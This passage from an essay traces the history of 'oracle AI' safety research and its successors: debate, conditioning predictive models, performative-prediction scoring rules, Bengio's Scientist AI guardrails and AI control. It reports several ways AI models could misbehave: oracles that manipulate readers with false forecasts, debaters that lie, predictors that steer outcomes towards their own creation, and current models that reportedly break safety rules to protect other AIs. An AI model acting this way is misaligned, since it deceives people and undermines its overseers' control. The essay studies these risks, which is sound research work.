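Karnofsky helped lead Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, and called his move from sceptic to advocate "a major factor" in its decision to fund work on AI risk. A funder who doubted that tools were feasible might have been less inclined to pay for research on them. But he does not describe turning down any oracle project, and his doubts did not amount to a policy against funding such projects.

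A general shortage of money is unlikely to explain the slowdown. Elon Musk made a large donation to AI safety research in 2015, and Open Philanthropy added to the grant programme that followed. Armstrong published his main oracle designs after this. The work was also cheap, since its main experiment used a tiny neural network and the contest offered $1,000 in prizes. It mostly needed researchers' time, which new funding could have drawn towards other approaches, particularly among people choosing their first research project. This effect is hard to detect from published work.

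Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong had been a senior researcher, closed in 2024, too late to have caused the slowdown. The number of posts had dropped four years earlier, and by March 2022 Armstrong was already listing the Institute among outside groups whose research might help his company. The Institute's trouble hiring before it closed may have mattered more, because it would have made it hard to replace Armstrong with someone who shared his interest in oracles. This is only a possibility, since no one involved seems to have described looking for a replacement.

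### What each explanation predicts

There are four main candidates for what slowed the research, and they lead one to expect somewhat different things.

| Explanation | When the work should slow | What researchers should say or do |
|---|---|---|
| The objection | Soon after 2012, 2014 or 2016 | Say that oracles can't compete, or turn to making agents safe |
| Technical failure | After somebody finds a serious flaw | Blame the flaw, or the shortage of useful questions |
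| The departure of a few people | When those people change subject | Give personal reasons for leaving, while others continue at about the same rate |
| A new kind of AI | When language models take over the field | Ask similar questions about language models |

The timing counts against the objection as the reason the work slowed, because its main versions were available by 2016 and the number of posts then rose. Its effect may have been delayed, since an argument can take years to persuade people and agents became more plausible as AI improved. Byrnes's defence shows that people were still discussing Gwern's essay in August 2019. But if the objection had been decisive, somebody who had worked on oracles would probably have said so, and nobody seems to have said publicly that they gave up because oracles would lose to agents. Armstrong's stated reasons concern the limits of human judgement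 and the centrality of the problem he chose. Byrnes added a note in 2022 disowning his old post but did not say which argument had changed his mind.

Their silence is only weak evidence that the objection didn't drive people away. If it persuaded five researchers to leave, and each had a 10% chance of mentioning it in public, the chance that none of them did is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the objection had driven people away should then lower that figure to about 37%.

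The calculation also includes only people who had started oracle research. A student who read Gwern's essay in 2016 and decided to study something else would be left out, and would have had no occasion to explain why. In a field where one person wrote more than half the posts, losing two or three such students could have mattered as much as losing Armstrong. Interviews with people who entered AI safety in those years might show how many of them considered oracles and what put them off.

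Technical failure fits the dates better. Three of Armstrong's last four tagged posts deal with dangerous messages or bargains between oracles, and he added no more after the contest results in 2020. Critics also stated technical objections more openly, as cousin_it did in 2019. But that objection was much weaker against short numerical forecasts, and researchers often keep working on a method with flaws of this size. The flaws seem more likely to have reduced Armstrong's enthusiasm than to have forced him to stop, though he never said they did either.

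The numbers best fit the explanation that a few people left, or more exactly that Armstrong did. Tagged posts fell by nine between 2019 and 2020, and he accounts for six of the nine. Other people's posts fell from four to one, which this explanation doesn't predict. But Dai's post discussed Armstrong's design, and Byrnes published his during the contest, so some of that activity probably depended on Armstrong too. The explanation doesn't cover why he lost interest or why nobody took his place. The objection and the technical problems could have contributed to either.

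The rise of language models came slightly too late to explain the drop. OpenAI began giving outsiders access to its language model GPT-3 in June 2020, the same month that Armstrong announced the contest results. Language models do help explain why the number of tagged posts rose again, to nine, in 2022. Four of the nine were about generative or language models, and none were by Armstrong. The word "oracle" also became less common in titles, appearing in three of the fifteen from 2022 and 2023, compared with nine of the eleven from 2019.

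## Did the ideas continue under other names?

Researchers can continue working on an idea under a new name, so the fall in posts tagged "oracle" doesn't prove that they abandoned the ideas. Citations and a comparison of the designs are better evidence.

### Two AIs arguing before a judge

The low-bandwidth oracle needed people who could tell whether an answer was right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train an AI on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Two copies of the AI each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The method relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

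Suppose two AIs, Alice and Bob, debate where a judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge can follow this one line of argument without comparing every destination, because an AI that defends a poor choice can expect its opponent to name a better one.

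A weak judge can check a very large calculation in a similar way. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below about a billion, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. She then splits that half in the same way, and after 30 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

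Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest player and a lying one took turns choosing them. The liar had to name its false digit in advance. When it could change its digit during the debate, accuracy fell to 74.4%. Neither player could lie about the pixels, so the judge's task was considerably easier than judging an argument in words.

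"AI safety via debate" discussed what developers might give up for safety, which Armstrong and O'Rorke did not. The paper sought safe methods that were "competitive with unsafe alternatives", so debate changes how developers train an AI without restricting its design. Once trained, the AI can answer without holding a debate, so users don't wait longer. But the paper raised the concern that an AI might need more capacity to win debates than to know the answer, which would leave it weaker than its rivals and make developers less likely to use the method. If debate lagged behind, the paper suggested, people could wait for it and still get most of the benefit, "as long as the delay is acceptable". Whether the delay is acceptable depends on competitors, as it did for Byrnes.

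Debate would still be useful if every customer wanted an agent instead of an oracle, because developers can train a robot by holding one debate about each action.

Irving and colleagues, like Armstrong, started with a question-answering machine that nobody trusts, and feared that a clever message might manipulate its reader. They doubted that one short sentence could do this, and expected an opposing debater to expose any longer attempt. But they dropped the central rule of the counterfactual oracle. A debater earns its reward by influencing its reader, and they admitted that training an AI to be convincing "sounds dangerous".

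"AI Safety via Debate" cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* but none of the papers on oracle design. According to the paper, the idea of debate came from trying to understand amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by putting smaller ones to an AI. The acknowledgments thank people met at a retreat that Armstrong's institute ran in January 2018, so some influence is possible. Still, debate seems to share a background with the oracle designs rather than derive from them.

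Research on debate is still active. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found what its title states, although earlier experiments had disagreed about whether debate helps judges. It also describes the problem of "obfuscated arguments", in which the dishonest side builds a case too long and complicated for the honest side to refute briefly. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe, which is encouraging if their beliefs are true.

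### Language models as forecasters

The counterfactual oracle has a clearer descendant in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), in which Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues asked how people could safely use a large language model, assuming that it works as a predictor of the text the world produces. Hubinger had won a small prize in Armstrong's contest, and his co-authors included Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, who wrote "Underspecification of Oracle AI".

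Hubinger and colleagues use a method called conditioning, in which they describe a situation and have the model predict what would follow. For example, they might show it evidence that a researcher has started a project, then ask what the researcher would have produced a year later. The best entries in Armstrong's contest used an oracle in almost the same way. The method also has the weakness that cousin_it found, because a model asked for a brilliant paper from the future may predict one written by a hostile AI. They therefore wanted the model to predict only what people would produce.

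They cite *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* when they discuss self-fulfilling forecasts. In their version, people commit to ignoring the model's output whenever a random number generator gives a certain result, then ask the model to predict a world in which the generator gave that result. Nobody ever has to ignore an output, because the model is only predicting a hypothetical world in which people do.

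Hubinger and colleagues were "generally pessimistic" about this, partly because conditioning a predictor on a rare event makes unusual explanations for it more probable. If the chance of an erasure is one in a million, the model might assign the same probability to a hidden AI having rigged the generator to produce one. Given an erasure, the model should then treat the two explanations as equally likely, so half of its predictions would come from a world that a hostile AI controls. If the chance of an erasure were one in 100, the hidden AI would account for only about one case in 10,000. Common erasures would therefore be safer here, although Armstrong preferred rare ones.

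Other companies' predictors would also still be running in the imagined world. The authors concluded that people should ask only about worlds with no powerful AI. They thought questions about the past were more promising, because a forecast cannot change the past, though a model with information about its own existence might still steer its predictions towards its own creation.

They devoted a chapter to whether such a system could compete with its rivals. They expected it to be about as easy to build because, as Barak also pointed out, developers already spent most of their computing power on teaching models to predict text. Its performance was less certain, because a model that predicts only people can do no more than people could. They took this limit to be what a group of very capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in perhaps five years. They hoped this would be enough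 to work out how to make the next, more powerful systems safe, an approach Byrnes had called bootstrapping.

They answered the capability argument by saying that the people whom the model predicts can plan, as an agent can. They conceded that an agent may be better at managing its own thinking, and considered this a serious problem when a model reasons step by step in writing, because the best way for an AI to divide up a task may not be a person's way. The chapter says much less about the demand argument. Their proposal rules out turning the model into an agent, so users who wanted a flight booked would still have to book it themselves.

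Later work mostly concerned how to score forecasts that people read. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) cites Armstrong's papers from 2012 and 2013 and distinguishes the forecast that scores best from the one that remains accurate once announced. Suppose an event happens with probability 0.3 + 0.5p when the announced forecast is p. A forecast of 60% is self-consistent, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, and its average squared error is 0.24. A forecast of 100% has a lower error, 0.20, although the event then happens 80% of the time. An oracle that maximises its score would therefore announce a false forecast of 100% and manipulate people into making the event more likely.

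*Joint Scoring Rules* cites the same two papers. Besides making predictors compete, it considers asking what will happen if readers react in a particular way, such as investors buying the shares. The forecast then can't change the outcome, because it could only do so by changing that reaction. But an oracle asked about several possible decisions might lie about one to steer people towards another.

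### A predictor that supervises agents

Bengio's Scientist AI is openly a successor to the oracle. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that an AI that only answers queries "is not a new idea", and cites Bostrom's book, Armstrong and O'Rorke, and "Thinking inside the box". Bengio and colleagues kept the counterfactual question but dropped the random device. A user asks how likely an event would be if the answer had no effect on the world, and the system works out the probability from its theories. They also kept something close to episodic reward. The system has no memory between questions, which makes it hard to pursue a plan across them.

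*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes the older research as an attempt to contain a superintelligence that already exists, and proposes instead to train a predictor that never develops preferences. This description is fair to "Thinking inside the box", which the paper cites, but less fair to the counterfactual oracle, since Armstrong designed its reward to remove the motive for manipulation. The paper credits the idea of disconnecting an answer from its effects to another 2017 paper, by Babcock and colleagues.

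The 2026 design also relies less on counterfactual questions. The predictor forecasts what will happen once people read its answer, which is the interpretation Heitzig prefers. Sometimes any of several answers would come true if given, as in his example of a founder whose start-up has either a 10% or a 90% chance of success depending on the forecast. Separate code then picks one by a written rule that people can inspect. The predictor no longer makes this choice, though it still affects the founder's company.

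Bengio and colleagues don't deny that companies and governments want agents. They write that competition is selecting for AIs that are "more agentic and autonomous", and that only global coordination can solve this. Like Byrnes, they hope coordination will be easier if people can get many of the benefits safely.

In the meantime, they propose using the predictor as a guardrail, a check on agents that other people build. An agent might propose installing a software patch, to take an example from *AI Safety* (2026). The predictor estimates how likely this is to cause harm, and the system blocks it if the risk is too high. The 2026 paper gives a precise rule for deciding whether to release one of the predictor's own answers. The system withholds the answer if

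logit P(harm if released) − logit P(harm if withheld) ≥ α

where logit p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and α is a threshold that the designers choose. If releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the left side is about 0.69, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold it. For an agent's actions, the designers also need a safe default for the agent to fall back on.

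A guardrail addresses much of Gwern's argument about slow reviewers. If a guardrail takes 6 seconds to review a decision that took the agent 6 seconds to make, removing the guardrail only doubles the speed. But the owner still has to want the check, and a cautious guardrail will block some harmless actions.

Someone also has to define harm. The 2026 paper leaves this to the designers and argues that their definition needn't be perfect. But it concedes that a definition that held up under strong optimisation would arguably solve the whole alignment problem, which is how to give an AI the right goals. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about Karnofsky's tool.

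The Scientist AI design also partly answers the claim that systems learn more when they choose their own data. The system would propose experiments, favouring those that best distinguish between competing theories, and people would carry them out. Karnofsky had suggested a similar arrangement for his tool.

The paper acknowledges that a bad actor could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and telling it what happened, similar to how Dai's contest entry had used an oracle. It proposes relying on guardrails, security and the law to prevent this.

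In June 2025, Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea, as Booth (2025) reported in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*. Bengio wrote in *Introducing LawZero* that the aim was a "completely non-agentic" AI that could help to check untrusted agents. By April 2026, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him, he believed that developers could turn the same honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The formal safety case announced in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) covers only the predictor and leaves the safety of agents built around it to other work, so it does not establish this claim.

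Wiblin's introduction mentions critics who think Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because the leading systems are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. Bengio doesn't expect technology alone to be enough. He told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands", and that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good.

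### Safer parts for an agent

Other people had already accepted that predictors would end up inside agents. One of them was the online participant who thought people would inevitably adapt oracles into agents. This participant expected an agent built around a predictor to be easier to align than any other realistic kind of first AGI. A language model does take on goals when it predicts what a character would say, but the participant expected those goals to have little influence as long as nobody keeps the model playing one character for a whole task.

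That is a demanding condition for an agent that works in the same role for hours. Bengio and colleagues also think a predictor that learns to continue human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. *AI Safety* suggests this as a possible reason some current models break safety rules to protect other AIs. LawZero would therefore train its predictor to explain what people write instead of imitating it. The predictor would treat "the author wrote X" as a fact and X itself as a hypothesis.

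Hubinger and colleagues were more hopeful about ordinary language models. Predicting text is a very simple goal for a system that already understands the world, so they saw less reason to expect training to produce one that secretly pursues something else. They considered this the easiest version of the inner alignment problem they knew of, though still not easy. If they are right, developers already have a fairly safe core for their agents, at least before further training changes it, and need not train the different one that Bengio proposes.

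### Which parts survived

| Idea from the oracle research | Where it continues | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Answering as if nobody will read the answer | Hubinger and colleagues; *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* | The erasure is only imagined |
| Proper scoring rules | *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*; *Joint Scoring Rules* | People read the forecasts |
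| Episodic reward | *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* | The system has no memory between questions |
| Using a limited AI to help make stronger ones safe | Hubinger and colleagues; *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* | The limited AI predicts researchers or proposes experiments |

None of this work continued to use real erasures. Everitt and colleagues expected in 2019 that the counterfactual method would help with incentive problems "in many other contexts". The method did spread, but mostly in the form Holtman was already using in 2021, where the erasure is only imagined. Users don't lose any answers this way, but the imagined erasures also produce no training data.

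The low-bandwidth oracle doesn't seem to have continued under another name either. A guardrail that can only allow or block an action gives a one-bit answer, but the predictor behind it can answer any question, so the resemblance is slight.

Physical confinement, the main precaution in 2012, is related to the current field of AI control, which constrains an AI from outside in case its goals are bad. Bengio and colleagues describe their guardrail as one such constraint. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also assumed the machine's goals might be bad, but they proposed confining an oracle, while the guardrail is mainly for agents.
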